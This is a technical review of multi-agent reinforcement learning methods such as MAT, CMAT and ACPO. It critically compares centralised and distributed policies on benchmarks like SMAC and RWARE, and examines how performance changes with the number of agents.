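HAPPO guarantees monotonic improvement, meaning that the team's expected return never falls, but it has to update the agents one at a time to do so. Wen and colleagues argue that MAT keeps this guarantee while updating all the agents at once, because each agent's probability ratio already depends on its predecessors' actions.

MAT's actual training differs from that scheme in ways that weaken the argument, so the guarantee applies to an idealised version of the algorithm. MAT trains on stored actions from the old policy but, unlike HAPPO, doesn't correct for the change in the earlier agents' probabilities. Liu and Liu also point out that the theorem requires each agent's own advantage, while MAT gives every agent the joint advantage. MAT also estimates its advantages with a neural network and uses one set of weights to control all the agents.

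Even in the idealised version, the guarantee is only that each policy does at least as well as the one before it, so it holds for a team that earns 7 in the Climb Game forever.

### Credit for what later agents did

Zhao and colleagues, who proposed the Consensus Multi-Agent Transformer (CMAT) as an alternative to MAT, argue that the joint advantage gives early agents credit or blame for later agents' actions. They use a one-step game in which agent 1 picks first:

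| | Agent 1 picks A | Agent 1 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 picks A | 1 | −100 |
| Agent 2 picks B | 0 | 100 |

Suppose agent 1 picks B and agent 2 replies with A. The team loses 100, so MAT makes both choices less likely. Agent 2 should indeed avoid answering B with A, but agent 1's B was half of the best joint action. If agent 1 then stops picking B, agent 2 can no longer learn how to reply to it. Agent 1 keeps picking A, agent 2 learns to answer with A, and the team settles for a reward of 1.

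If both agents choose their actions uniformly at random, V is 0.25 and agent 1's action B has an average value of 0, so B's own advantage is −0.25. The joint advantage after B is about −100 or +100, depending on agent 2's reply. Agent 1 must therefore learn from a signal of −0.25 amid noise about 400 times as large.

The credit is still correct on average. Each later agent's advantage averages to zero because it compares that agent's action with the average over its own policy. An agent's action doesn't affect the advantages of the agents before it, so those advantages don't change its preferences. At the start of each PPO update, the joint advantage therefore gives the same average gradient as each agent's own advantage would, though clipping can break this equality later in the update. Much of the difficulty is noise, which larger batches reduce, although Liu and Liu suspect a bias in what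 MAT optimises and Zhao and colleagues blame biased value estimates.

With accurate averages, MAT should solve this game easily. B becomes agent 1's better choice once agent 2 answers B with B slightly more than half the time (50.5% at most). Even a factored policy should succeed, because if agent 1 plays A and B equally often, agent 2 earns an average of 50 from B and −49.5 from A. The game therefore shows the effect of a few unlucky samples, whereas the Climb Game misleads factored learners however many samples they have.

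### A critic that sees the earlier choices

MAT's critic takes only the observations as input. The noise would shrink if it also took the actions already chosen. Its estimate after m choices would then be Q(o, a₁, …, aₘ), and the differences between successive estimates would give each agent's own advantage.

Aso-Mollar and Onaindia (2025), in *An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems*, describe a method with such a critic. They turn the team's problem into a single-agent one in which a "supervisor" assigns actions to the agents one at a time. The supervisor sees the state and the assignments so far. It receives no reward until it has assigned the last agent's action. The team then executes the joint action, and the environment moves to its next state.

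With six agents and five actions each, the supervisor chooses among five actions at a time instead of 15,625 combinations. But each original state becomes 19,531 states by Aso-Mollar and Onaindia's formula, one for every full or partial assignment of actions. They expect neural networks to handle many states better than many actions, because a network can generalise between similar states.

Aso-Mollar and Onaindia trained the supervisor with ordinary PPO on three kinds of task: agents passing through a corridor, cars crossing a junction and a team battle. They trained five models per task and ran each 20 times. The best runs achieved the optimal reward, but the averages were much worse. With ten cars at the junction, where each collision subtracts 10 points, the best run scored −0.92 and the average was −2,798. They suspect that their method favours agents that can act independently, although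 they built it to coordinate agents.

The supervisor was not compared with any other method. At the junction, each car can only move or brake, so four cars have 16 joint actions and ten have 1,024. A policy with one output for each joint action would have been feasible, and comparing it with the supervisor could have shown whether choosing actions sequentially caused the poor averages.

Another possible cause is their discount factor of 0.99, which applies to every assignment because the supervisor makes each one as a separate step. With ten cars, each step of the environment therefore multiplies later rewards by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, so the supervisor gives less weight to future rewards when the team is larger.

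### Settling for a poor equilibrium

In theory, methods that update one agent at a time are guaranteed to converge only to a Nash equilibrium. According to Wen and colleagues, MAT needs to change the order of the agents at every iteration to keep even this guarantee. An equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best joint action. In Zhao and colleagues' game, (A, A) would remain an equilibrium of the simultaneous game even if the reward for (B, B) rose from 100 to a million.

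The bad equilibrium is less stable under an autoregressive policy, because it lasts only as long as agent 2 would respond badly to B. If agent 2 learned the right response to every action, including those agent 1 no longer takes, agent 1 would learn that B leads to a reward of 100 and switch to it. But agent 2 learns only from situations that occur, so the policy must keep exploring.

*ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to train distributed policies. It analyses the simultaneous decision as if the agents chose in turn. Later agents do not see earlier agents' actions, but they can work out the probabilities of those actions if every agent sees the same state and has copies of the policies. Each agent has its own critic, which learns to predict the next agent's value. The last agent's critic learns from the reward and the first agent's value at the next time step. The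 discount for each agent's turn is γ^(1/n), so a full round of n agents discounts future rewards by γ.

They illustrate the method with a game in which two agents get a reward of 5 if both pick A, 10 if both pick B, 20 if both pick C, and −20 if their picks differ. Both agents start out picking A 60% of the time. If they split the rest evenly between B and C, the average reward is −5 for picking A, −14 for B and −12 for C. Independent and alternating updates therefore both end at (A, A), with a reward of 5. HASPI, a method that adds a bonus for random behaviour, reached 20 with one setting of that bonus but only 5 with another.

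The tabular form of ACPO, which stores a value for every case, reaches 20 from any starting point. Agent 2 learns the best reply to each policy agent 1 might choose, so agent 1 can compare 5, 10 and 20 directly. Matsunaga and colleagues prove that this form converges to the best joint policy when all agents see the state, but the proof doesn't extend to neural networks. The result also shows that a team can benefit from reasoning in sequence during training and still act simultaneously.

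### Does the order matter?

In principle, an autoregressive policy can represent any joint distribution over actions whatever order the agents choose in, because any such distribution is the product of the first agent's probabilities, the second agent's given the first's action, and so on. But the order can affect how easily the policy learns. Liu and Liu suggest that some teams have dominant agents, whose actions matter most, and assistants that should decide after them.

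According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier studies found that the order in which agents choose their actions can substantially affect MAT's performance. Two extensions of MAT from 2025, AOAD-MAT and PMAT, learn this order together with the actions. PMAT uses Plackett-Luce sampling, which gives each agent a score and draws the agents one at a time, choosing among those remaining with probabilities proportional to their scores.

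If the network learns the order in which agents act, the same team reward must teach it both a good order and good actions. This is a harder problem than the number of possible orders, which Zhao and colleagues raise as an objection. Although n agents have n! possible orders, a Plackett-Luce module needs only n scores to describe a distribution over all of them.

Liu and Liu found that the order in which agents act made little difference in JointPPO, their autoregressive method. On the SMAC map MMM2, where the team has several types of unit, they compared four orders: a fixed order by unit type, its reverse, a random order and a learned one. For the learned order, a second network predicted a graph of which agents depend on which at every time step, and agents acted after those they depended on. Agents learned slightly faster with this order, but all four orders led to similarly high win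 rates. The second network required so much computation that Liu and Liu used the fixed order by default. They compared the orders on only one map, so order could matter more elsewhere.

A fixed order also stops the policy from being permutation equivariant, even if the order doesn't affect the average reward, because a robot moved from fourth place to first must choose its action without knowing what the others will do.

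### A shared plan and simultaneous choices

CMAT avoids ordering the agents by generating a sequence of plan vectors instead of a sequence of actions. Its encoder compresses the joint observation into one vector, e₀, which the critic also uses to estimate value. The decoder turns e₀ into e₁, then e₁ into e₂, and so on, using the same weights at each step. Another layer combines all of these vectors into a single consensus vector. Each agent then chooses its action based on the consensus vector and its own encoded observation, without seeing any other agent's choice.

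Zhao and colleagues write the policy as

π(a | o) = π(c | o) × π₁(a₁ | o, c) × … × πₙ(aₙ | o, c).

If c were random, this would let the agents coordinate their random choices. For example, one value of c could mean "both pick A" and another "both pick B". The team could then try each plan without one agent picking A while the other picks B, even though the agents choose simultaneously.

In the version that Zhao and colleagues built and tested, c is not random. The network computes it as a fixed function of the joint observation, c = μ(o), so π(c | o) is always 1 and the policy becomes

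π(a | o) = π₁(a₁ | o, μ(o)) × … × πₙ(aₙ | o, μ(o)).

This is a factored policy, because the consensus vector c is an intermediate result inside the network and the agents' random choices are independent given the joint observation. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that this version cannot represent correlations between actions that MAT can. It can still represent the best deterministic joint action, and c can change with the observation.

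This weakens their account of how CMAT solves the two-by-two game. They argue that losing 100 on (B, A) makes agent 1 less likely to pick B only under the current consensus, and doesn't change its behaviour under a better consensus c\*. But the game has only one observation, so at any point in training the network produces only one c. The agents can't try B under c\* until training has moved c to c\*, and meanwhile the loss makes agent 1 less likely to pick B.

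Zhao and colleagues make the same criticism of Triple-BERT, an earlier centralised method for assigning ride-sharing trips to vehicles. Triple-BERT also chooses all actions at once. It sets the probability of a joint action to z(π₁(a₁ | o) × … × πₙ(aₙ | o)), where z is an increasing function, so one joint action is more probable than another exactly when the product of its individual probabilities is higher. Zhao and colleagues note that this assumption doesn't always hold and that a loss from (B, A) can make agent 1 avoid B. With a deterministic c, CMAT has the same weakness.

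CMAT may still learn better than a simpler factored policy, because the repeated decoder steps let the network do more computation before the agents choose. In ablation tests with five random seeds, replacing the combined vector with only the last one reduced performance in most scenarios. Using the same number of decoder steps as agents was a good default. Fewer steps left too little computation to form a plan, and more steps made training harder. These results suggest that the repeated computation helps, but they can't show any benefit from coordinated random choices, because this version doesn't make them.

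CMAT also loses some of the speed that simultaneous choice might offer. By default, it needs ten sequential decoder steps for ten robots, as MAT does. During training, MAT can run these steps in parallel because the actions are already stored, but CMAT has to recompute its vectors in sequence because they change whenever the weights do.

Zhao and colleagues show that a random c would need as many different values as the smallest number of factored policies whose weighted average gives the desired joint probabilities. A deterministic joint action needs one value, and an even choice between (A, A) and (B, B) needs two. With one value for every joint action, the policy could represent anything that MAT can, but ten robots with five actions each would then need up to 9,765,625 values. Zhao and colleagues left the random version for future work because sampling c adds noise and makes training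 less stable.

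## How much do centralised policies gain on the standard benchmarks?

In published comparisons, the results for centralised policies range from no gain on the easier StarCraft maps to more than four times the baseline score in a simulated warehouse. Most of these comparisons change the policy network as well as the information it receives, so the joint observation may not explain all of the gain.

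### The same algorithms with a centralised network

Xu and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained QMIX, QPLEX, MAA2C and MAPPO both in their usual distributed form and as CPE versions with a GLPE policy network, called CPE-QMIX, CPE-QPLEX and so on. They trained all four algorithms on Spread and RWARE for 40.05 million steps, but only QMIX and QPLEX on SMAC, for 10.05 million steps. They ran each version with five random seeds.

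The centralised versions used settings that earlier researchers had chosen for the distributed ones, which if anything favours the distributed versions. However, the learning curves show 75% confidence intervals. With five runs, a 95% interval would be about twice as wide, so small differences between the curves may be due to chance.

For SMAC, Xu and colleagues chose four of the hardest maps. These are the final win rates, in per cent, of each version's best run:

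| Map | QMIX | CPE-QMIX | QPLEX | CPE-QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z | 42.8 | 61.3 | 0.0 | 57.5 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 65.9 | 75.9 | 77.5 | 84.4 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 99.4 | 97.8 | 99.4 | 97.5 |
| corridor | 93.1 | 98.1 | 82.5 | 96.3 |

In the curves averaged over all five runs, Xu and colleagues single out corridor, a map with a narrow passage, as the map where the centralised versions clearly outperform the others. They attribute this to crowding and describe the map as having 20 units per side. But the standard map has six agents against 24 enemies, and their published parameter counts fit that version, so the policy controlled only six agents.

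If we compare only the best runs, the gains are largest on 6h_vs_8z, where six ranged units fight eight stronger melee units. None of the five QPLEX runs won a battle in its final tests, while the best CPE-QPLEX run won more than half of its battles.

On 27m_vs_30m, the averaged curves of all four versions reach a win rate of 1.0, and the centralised versions reach it sooner. In the table, the distributed versions win only five or six more battles out of 320.

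### Spread without a view of the other agents

In Spread, the team loses points in proportion to the distance between each landmark and its nearest agent, and for collisions. The best runs of the two value decomposition methods scored as follows:

| Agents | QMIX | CPE-QMIX | QPLEX | CPE-QPLEX | Larger of the two gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −833 | −733 | −893 | −725 | 168.76 (QPLEX) |
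| 5 | −1,732 | −1,404 | −1,694 | −1,392 | 327.34 (QMIX) |
| 8 | −6,425 | −5,992 | −6,424 | −5,466 | 958.24 (QPLEX) |

The advantage is substantial at each team size. Xu and colleagues conclude that it strengthens as the team grows. It does in absolute terms, but not relative to the difficulty of the task, because the total loss also grows about sevenfold between four and eight agents. As a share of the distributed version's loss, the gains in the last column are 19% with four agents, 19% with five and 15% with eight. For QMIX alone, the share falls to 7% with eight agents.

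In the averaged curves, centralised policies outperform distributed ones for all four algorithms, with substantial gains for QMIX, QPLEX and MAA2C. The distributed versions of QPLEX and MAA2C also learned unstably, with widely varying rewards. Xu and colleagues suggest that a centralised policy makes learning more stable because the other agents are no longer a changing part of each agent's environment.

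Xu and colleagues hid the agents from one another, which favours a centralised policy. Each agent sees the landmarks and its own position and velocity, but cannot tell which landmark a teammate is heading for or whether a teammate is in its way. Each agent has an identity code, so the team could assign landmarks by a fixed convention, but the agents would often travel further than necessary and could not see a collision coming. A centralised policy can instead send each agent to a nearby landmark. The measured gain therefore comes from seeing teammates that the agents could not otherwise see, and it would probably be smaller in the standard version of the task.

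### Deliveries in the warehouse

The largest relative gains are on RWARE, where each delivery earns one point. Xu and colleagues used teams of four robots on two maps, "tiny" and "small", with the "hard" setting, which requests fewer shelves at a time. The best runs again:

| Map | QMIX | CPE-QMIX | Increase | QPLEX | CPE-QPLEX | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 21.52 | 27.41 | 27% | 23.20 | 44.57 | 92% |
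| Small | 3.64 | 5.92 | 63% | 3.84 | 16.45 | 328% |

Xu and colleagues write that CPE improved QPLEX and MAPPO by over 200% on the tiny map. But in the best runs, QPLEX's score rose from 23.20 to 44.57, an increase of 92%. The claim may refer to the average over all five runs. That average would then have more than tripled, and since the average with CPE cannot exceed the best run's 44.57, distributed QPLEX would have to average less than 14.9. Some of its runs must then have scored far below its best, so a good part of the gain would come from fewer failed runs, and the rest from better policies. The claim could also mean that the score rose *to* over 200% of its old value, which would only require distributed QPLEX to average less than 22.3.

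The best score previously reported on this task was 27.85 ± 19.71, by MAT-Dec, a variant of the Multi-Agent Transformer in which each agent acts by itself. CPE-QPLEX clearly beat this score, but the best CPE-QMIX run reached only 27.41, so a centralised version of one algorithm did no better than a distributed version of another. MAT-Dec's scores also varied so much that its best runs may have scored about as well as the best run of CPE-QPLEX.

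Four robots with five actions each have only 625 joint actions, so a network with one output per joint action, like JAC in the maintenance study, would have been feasible. Comparing GLPE with such a network would have shown how much the GLPE design contributes. The results also provide no evidence about larger fleets.

### What the policies respond to

Xu and colleagues tested whether the centralised policy uses its extra information by running the best QPLEX and CPE-QPLEX models from the tiny map for ten episodes each. They recorded every robot's observations and chosen actions, then plotted the observations in two dimensions using t-SNE, which places similar data points close together. They coloured each point by action and outlined the dense clusters. "Turn left" and "turn right" are opposing choices, so their clusters should overlap little if a policy distinguishes situations well.

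When the points represented only each robot's own observation, the two policies looked similar, with little overlap between the two turns. Xu and colleagues then added the mean of all the robots' observations to each point and repeated the procedure. With QPLEX, the clusters spread out and the two turns overlapped more, while the turns stayed better separated with CPE-QPLEX. Xu and colleagues conclude that the joint observation contains information that resolves ambiguous choices.

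The plots suggest only that CPE-QPLEX responds to the rest of the team, not that this response produced the additional 21 points. A distributed policy never receives the team mean, so the mean cannot directly affect its choices. Adding the mean to its plot could therefore blur the clusters even if the mean were useless for the task. A centralised policy does receive the mean, so its actions should follow it more closely.

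### MAT and its distributed variant

In 2022, Wen and colleagues compared MAT with several distributed methods on 15 SMAC maps. One was their own MAT-Dec, which keeps MAT's encoder to estimate values but replaces the decoder with a separate actor for each agent. Some of the win rates, in per cent:

| Map | MAT | MAT-Dec | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25m | 100 | 86.9 | 100 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 90.6 | 83.1 | 88.2 |
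| 27m_vs_30m | 100 | 95.3 | 93.1 |
| MMM2 | 93.8 | 91.2 | 81.8 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 98.8 | 93.8 | 88.4 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 96.5 | 85.3 | 84.3 |
| Mean of all 15 maps | 98.6 | 94.8 | 92.7 |

MAT had the highest or joint highest score on all 15 maps, but it had little room to do much better than the distributed methods. It won 100% of its battles on 11 maps, and the best distributed method equalled its score on eight. On the other seven, the best distributed method was between 1.9 and 11.2 points behind. Picking the best of five methods on each map favours the distributed methods, but it shows that good distributed policies exist for most of these battles.

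On the 25m map, where two groups of 25 marines fight, MAT won every battle and beat MAT-Dec by 13 percentage points. MAPPO also won every battle, with a distributed policy, so the agents' own observations were sufficient, and MAT-Dec must have done worse because it learned a worse policy than it could have. Sharing a network made far more difference on this map than sharing observations. HAPPO, which is also distributed, won only 0.6% of its battles. Wen and colleagues explain that HAPPO trains 25 separate networks, whereas MAPPO trains one shared network on the experience of all 25 marines.

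On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the hardest map for the distributed methods, MAT was also more consistent. The standard deviation of its win rate was 1.3 points, compared with 7.5 for MAT-Dec and 19.4 for MAPPO.

Wen and colleagues also tested MAT on Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which divides the joints of a simulated robot among several agents, and on short attacking plays with two to four agents in Google Research Football. They report that MAT outperformed MAPPO and HAPPO in football and on almost all of the MuJoCo tasks, but they show only learning curves, without a table of scores. MAPPO has a disadvantage in MuJoCo that is unrelated to missing information, because it uses the same network for joints with different functions, such as a thigh and a foot. Wen and colleagues expect a "foot" agent to learn badly from a thigh's experience. MAT avoids this problem because it can treat the two joints differently.

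### CMAT on nine harder tasks

By 2026, Zhao and colleagues considered the easier SMAC maps no longer useful for comparing methods, because many could win every battle. They tested CMAT, which chooses all actions at once from a shared plan, on three tasks from each of three testbeds:

| Testbed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| SMAC | MMM2, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z |
| Multi-Agent MuJoCo | Ant with eight agents, HalfCheetah and Walker2d with six each |
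| Google Research Football | Easy counterattack, pass and shoot with keeper, three against one with keeper |

Zhao and colleagues compared CMAT with three centralised methods (MAT, PMAT and a modified Triple-BERT) and two distributed ones (MAPPO and HAPPO), using five random seeds. CMAT did best on most of the nine tasks. After further training with either the planning part or the action-choosing part of the network frozen, it did best on all nine. These fine-tuned versions started from a fully trained CMAT, which gave them a head start over the other methods. The paper reports learning curves instead of final scores, so the size of the lead is hard to state.

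Zhao and colleagues' hardware could run only eight simulations in parallel, fewer than MAT's recommended settings require, and they acknowledge that some results differ from those originally published. They argue that the comparison is still fair because every method ran under the same conditions. But fewer parallel simulations usually mean smaller batches of experience, which may have hurt MAT more than CMAT because MAT's shared advantage is especially noisy for the agents that choose first.

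### How much depends on the implementation

The measured gain from centralisation on SMAC depends partly on how well the distributed baseline is tuned. On the map 27m_vs_30m, Wen and colleagues (2022) report a 61-point lead for MAT over ordinary distributed QMIX, which had a win rate of 39.2% after 10 million steps. Xu and colleagues trained QMIX for almost the same number of steps, using settings from a later software library, and it converged to a win rate of 1.0. A distributed QMIX tuned this well would erase nearly all of MAT's lead on this map.

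Distributed methods can also score higher than centralised ones. On 6h_vs_8z, the best run of the centralised CPE-QMIX won 61.3% of its battles, compared with 88.4% for distributed MAPPO in the 2022 study. Scores from different papers are not strictly comparable, since versions of the game and methods of averaging differ. But with gaps this large, a centralised method's lead over a distributed one is weak evidence for centralisation unless researchers tuned both equally well.

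Distributed methods are also still improving. Matsunaga and colleagues report that ACPO, which handles the agents in sequence during training but lets them act separately, beat strong baselines on RWARE, Multi-Agent MuJoCo and SMACv2, a more varied successor to SMAC, and that its lead widened as the number of agents grew. The distributed scores in earlier comparisons are therefore not the best that distributed policies can achieve.

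### Distributed agents against full-view controllers

An older experiment found that distributed agents could nearly match centralised ones. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA and compared its win rates in small StarCraft battles with published results for two centralised controllers. One was a deep Q-learning network (DQN), and the other, GMEZO, chose the units' actions one after another, each given the earlier choices, much as MAT did six years later.

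Foerster and colleagues deliberately made the task harder for the distributed agents. Each unit could see only as far as its weapons could reach, and it could not use the game's "attack-move" command, which walks a unit into range before it fires. The centralised controllers saw the whole battle and could use the command. A simple handwritten rule, which sends units into range and makes them all attack one enemy at a time, played under both sets of conditions. Win rates are in per cent:

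| Battle | Rule, limited view | COMA, average | COMA, best | Rule, full view | DQN, full view | GMEZO, full view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 87 | 98 | 74 | – | – |
| 5 marines | 66 | 81 | 95 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 82 | 98 | 82 | 70 | 74 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 47 | 65 | 68 | 61 | 90 |

With five marines, the best COMA agents came within five points of GMEZO, even though they played under harder conditions. The handwritten rule lost 32 points under those conditions, which gives a rough idea of their effect, and learning made up for most of this loss.

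The other battles give less support to the claim that the two kinds of controller performed similarly. COMA's lead with five wraiths means little, because the centralised controllers had trained on a larger map. With dragoons and zealots, COMA's best agents beat the centralised DQN but were 25 points behind GMEZO, and COMA's average was below the handwritten rule's. The comparison also uses COMA's best agents, chosen from 35 training runs per battle. On average, COMA was 19 points behind GMEZO even with five marines.

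The experiment does not isolate the value of a central view either, because the centralised controllers also had a more powerful command and used different learning algorithms. It does show that a well-trained distributed team can overcome a large disadvantage in some battles.

Recent comparisons are mixed too. *Coordination Matters* (2026) tested centralised, CTDE and fully decentralised methods on tasks of different sizes and found trade-offs between them. A DQN with one output per joint action did well only in the smallest configurations, because its output layer soon became too large. A factored version often performed competitively while its agents interfered relatively little with one another's assignments. This suggests that task scores can miss some effects of centralised control, since two teams may finish the same number of tasks but waste different amounts of effort.

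*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) compared centralised and independent learners that stored every value in a table instead of using neural networks. In each state, the centralised learner had to estimate the values of 25 joint actions, while each independent learner had only five actions. The centralised learner tried a much smaller share of its options. Choosing the joint action centrally helped in only some settings, and the study suggests that it may help only where the team has already tried the joint actions. The study also cites an earlier comparison in which a centralised controller found better solutions with ample experience but lost this advantage in larger settings.

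### Separating information from the network

A centralised policy can score higher because it has more information, because its network is larger or better structured, or because it learns in a different way. The main comparisons vary these factors as follows:

| Comparison | Information available when acting | Policy network | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPLEX and CPE-QPLEX | Differs | Differs | Same |
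| MAT-Dec and MAT | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| MAPPO and MAT | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| MLP and GLPE network, both in QMIX | Same | Differs | Same |
| Triple-BERT and CMAT | Same | Differs | Similar |
| Handwritten rule with limited and full view | Differs | None | None |

The performance gap between MAT and MAT-Dec does not measure the value of the joint observation alone, because the two methods differ in two other ways. MAT-Dec lacks the autoregressive decoder, so its agents cannot see one another's actions. Wen and colleagues also gave MAT-Dec a separate advantage estimate for each agent, whereas MAT uses one for the whole team.

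Network design matters even when the methods compared receive the same information. The GLPE network beat an MLP on Spread although both received the joint observation. Zhao and colleagues point out that if CMAT's shared plan were useless, the network could ignore it and behave like Triple-BERT. Since both of these methods also receive the joint observation, CMAT's lead over Triple-BERT reflects its design.

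Extra parameters alone are unlikely to explain the gains that Xu and colleagues measured. The largest increase in parameters, 47%, was on 27m_vs_30m, where the final win rate did not improve. In the small warehouse, the score quadrupled with only 13% more parameters. Zhao and colleagues note that in deep reinforcement learning, simply enlarging a network often makes it learn worse.

Structure is harder to rule out. Xu and colleagues themselves credit the GLPE architecture with part of the gain on SMAC, where agents already observe a lot. A simple control would help to settle the question. In a GLPE layer, the team term could take each agent's own observation instead of the team mean:

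yᵢ = v(xᵢ) + tanh( v_pool(xᵢ) ).

This network has the same layers and number of weights as the centralised one, but it is distributed because agent i receives nothing from the other agents. Its lead over the ordinary distributed network would measure the effect of size and structure, and the centralised network's further lead would measure the effect of shared information. Xu and colleagues did not run this control or report results on the standard version of Spread. Agents can already see one another in that version, so any large remaining gain would probably come from the network or its training.

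The maintenance study by Bhustali and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of information, because it compares distributed policies with a near-optimal plan that doesn't depend on a neural network. No similar comparison exists for SMAC, RWARE or football, so the benchmark results are strongest as evidence about particular algorithms. For example, anyone who already uses QPLEX with four warehouse robots and can share the robots' observations has good reason to try a GLPE network, even if the source of its advantage is unclear.

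## What happens when the number of agents changes?

The number of agents can vary in three ways. A designer may use the same network architecture for teams of different sizes but train new weights for each size. The same trained weights may have to control a team whose size did not occur in training. Agents may also join or leave during an episode, for example when a warehouse robot's battery runs out.

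Xu and colleagues tested only weights trained separately for each team size. They leave to future work using one trained network at several team sizes and training with curricula in which the number of agents varies. Their results therefore don't show whether weights trained with four warehouse robots would still work with five.

### Why accepting any number is not enough

For each robot, a GLPE layer adds a term based on the robot's own observation to a term based on the team's mean observation. If robots A, B and C observe 1, 3 and 5, the mean is 3. If a fourth robot joins and also observes 3, the mean stays 3, so the layer's outputs for A, B and C don't change.

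A second layer can detect some of these changes, but extra layers don't help if every observation occurs twice. The mean of any function of the observations is the same for 1, 3, 5 as for 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, so each robot in the larger team gets the same output as its counterpart in the smaller one. Self-attention without position codes also gives both teams the same outputs, because it splits each robot's weight between two copies. Identity codes would distinguish the copies, but a new robot would need a code that the network wasn't trained on.

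A policy can perform much worse without information about the number of agents. Suppose exactly one of several identical robots should fetch a shelf, and each decides independently. Three robots do best if each goes with probability 1/3, and exactly one then goes 44% of the time. If six robots each keep the 1/3 probability, exactly one goes 26% of the time, compared with 40% if each goes with probability 1/6.

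Giving the network several summaries partly solves this problem. *PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of the agents' features, because a single statistic can be the same for different teams. In the example with 1, 3 and 5, adding a fourth robot that observes 3 lowers the variance from 2.67 to 2. However, duplicating every agent's features leaves the mean, minimum and maximum unchanged, and the variance too if its formula divides by the number of agents.

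A sum reflects the size of the team, but it can fall outside the range that the network was trained on. If each observation lies between 0 and 5, a network trained with four robots only receives sums up to 20. Twenty robots with a mean observation of 3 have a sum of 60, and training didn't determine how the network should respond to that value. If the team term also passes through a tanh, all large sums give almost the same output, so the term carries little information about the team.

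### Attention spreads thin

Softmax attention has a different problem. Suppose one robot is relevant to robot A's decision and its score is 3 points above everyone else's. Among n robots, its weight is

e³ / (e³ + n − 1).

The weight falls as the team grows, even though the scores are as good as before:

| Robots | Weight with a lead of 3 points | Lead needed to keep a weight of 0.83 | Weight if scores grow with log n |
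|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 3.8 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 5.5 | 0.97 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 7.8 | 1.00 |

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if attention scores stay within fixed limits, every attention weight must shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows. An attention head trained on sets of up to 16 items spread its weights towards uniform on larger sets.

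The output can still be useful when attention is spread thin. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a layer can map irrelevant inputs to directions that it then discards. With 50 robots, the summary would then be 0.29 times the relevant robot's value instead of 0.83 times, and a later normalisation step could restore its size. This works only if the network can tell from the robots' features which ones are irrelevant.

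One remedy, shown in the last column of the table, is to multiply all scores by a constant times the logarithm of n. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes this method for language models that search large collections of documents. Equal scores stay equal after the multiplication, so the network can still take a plain average.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), a study of attention on tables of cards, tested the same idea by varying the temperature, a number that divides the attention scores. At the best temperature for 8 cards, attention failed on tables of 48 or more, and at the best temperature for 32 cards, it failed on tables of 256 or more. A temperature that fell with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs gave the right answer at every size tried, up to 364 cards.

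Sharpening attention does not correct errors in the scores. In another of the study's tests, networks learned to pick the highest-priority item from sets of at most 16. Even with all the attention weight on the top-scoring item, they picked correctly in only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items, because larger sets contain priorities so close together that small scoring errors change the ranking. Teams of a few dozen agents are much smaller than that, but the thinning of attention shown in the table starts with the first agent added.

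With mean pooling, the designer can give the network the number of agents, n, as an extra input. The network can then in principle recover the sum, which is n times the mean. But if every training episode has four robots, n never changes, and the network cannot learn how to use other values. The extra input is therefore useful only if training includes several team sizes.

### Moving MAT to new battles

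Wen and colleagues tested in 2022 whether MAT's training carries over to new tasks. They pre-trained MAT and MAPPO on eight SMAC maps, with 10 million examples in total, and tried both on six other maps. They measured the median win rate with no new data and with 1%, 5% and 10% of the usual amount. As a control, they trained MAT from scratch on the same small amounts. The table gives win rates in per cent:

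| Map | Team size | Size in pre-training? | MAT, no new data | MAPPO, no new data | MAT, 10% | MAPPO, 10% | MAT from scratch, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 8 | Yes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 18.8 | 21.9 | 3.8 |
| MMM2 | 10 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 62.5 | 36.2 | 0 |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 2 | No | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | No | 3.1 | 3.1 | 100 | 97.5 | 100 |
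| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | No | 0 | 9.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 0.3 |

Without new data, both MAT and the distributed MAPPO failed on every map except 8m. 8m barely tested transfer, because pre-training included 8m_vs_9m, a harder map with the same eight marines. 27m_vs_30m comes closest to changing only the number of agents, since pre-training included a battle with 25 marines a side. Even there, MAT won no battles and the distributed MAPPO won 9.4% of them. The failure may not be due to team size alone, because winning with 27 marines against 30 also takes better tactics than winning with 25 against 25.

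Pre-training was more useful as a starting point for further training. With 10% of the data, pre-trained MAT won 71.2% of battles on 27m_vs_30m, while MAT trained from scratch won 0.3%. On 1c3s5z, however, pre-training gave no advantage. With 5% of the data, pre-trained MAT won 82.5% of battles and MAT trained from scratch won 87.5%.

Wen and colleagues describe MAT as a strong few-shot learner regardless of changes in the number of agents. For new team sizes, the evidence for this comes mainly from the 27m_vs_30m map, since MAPPO did about as well on the other two maps with 10% of the data. Their second transfer experiment, on a simulated running robot, disables one joint at a time and doesn't change the number of agents.

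### Training on a mixture of team sizes

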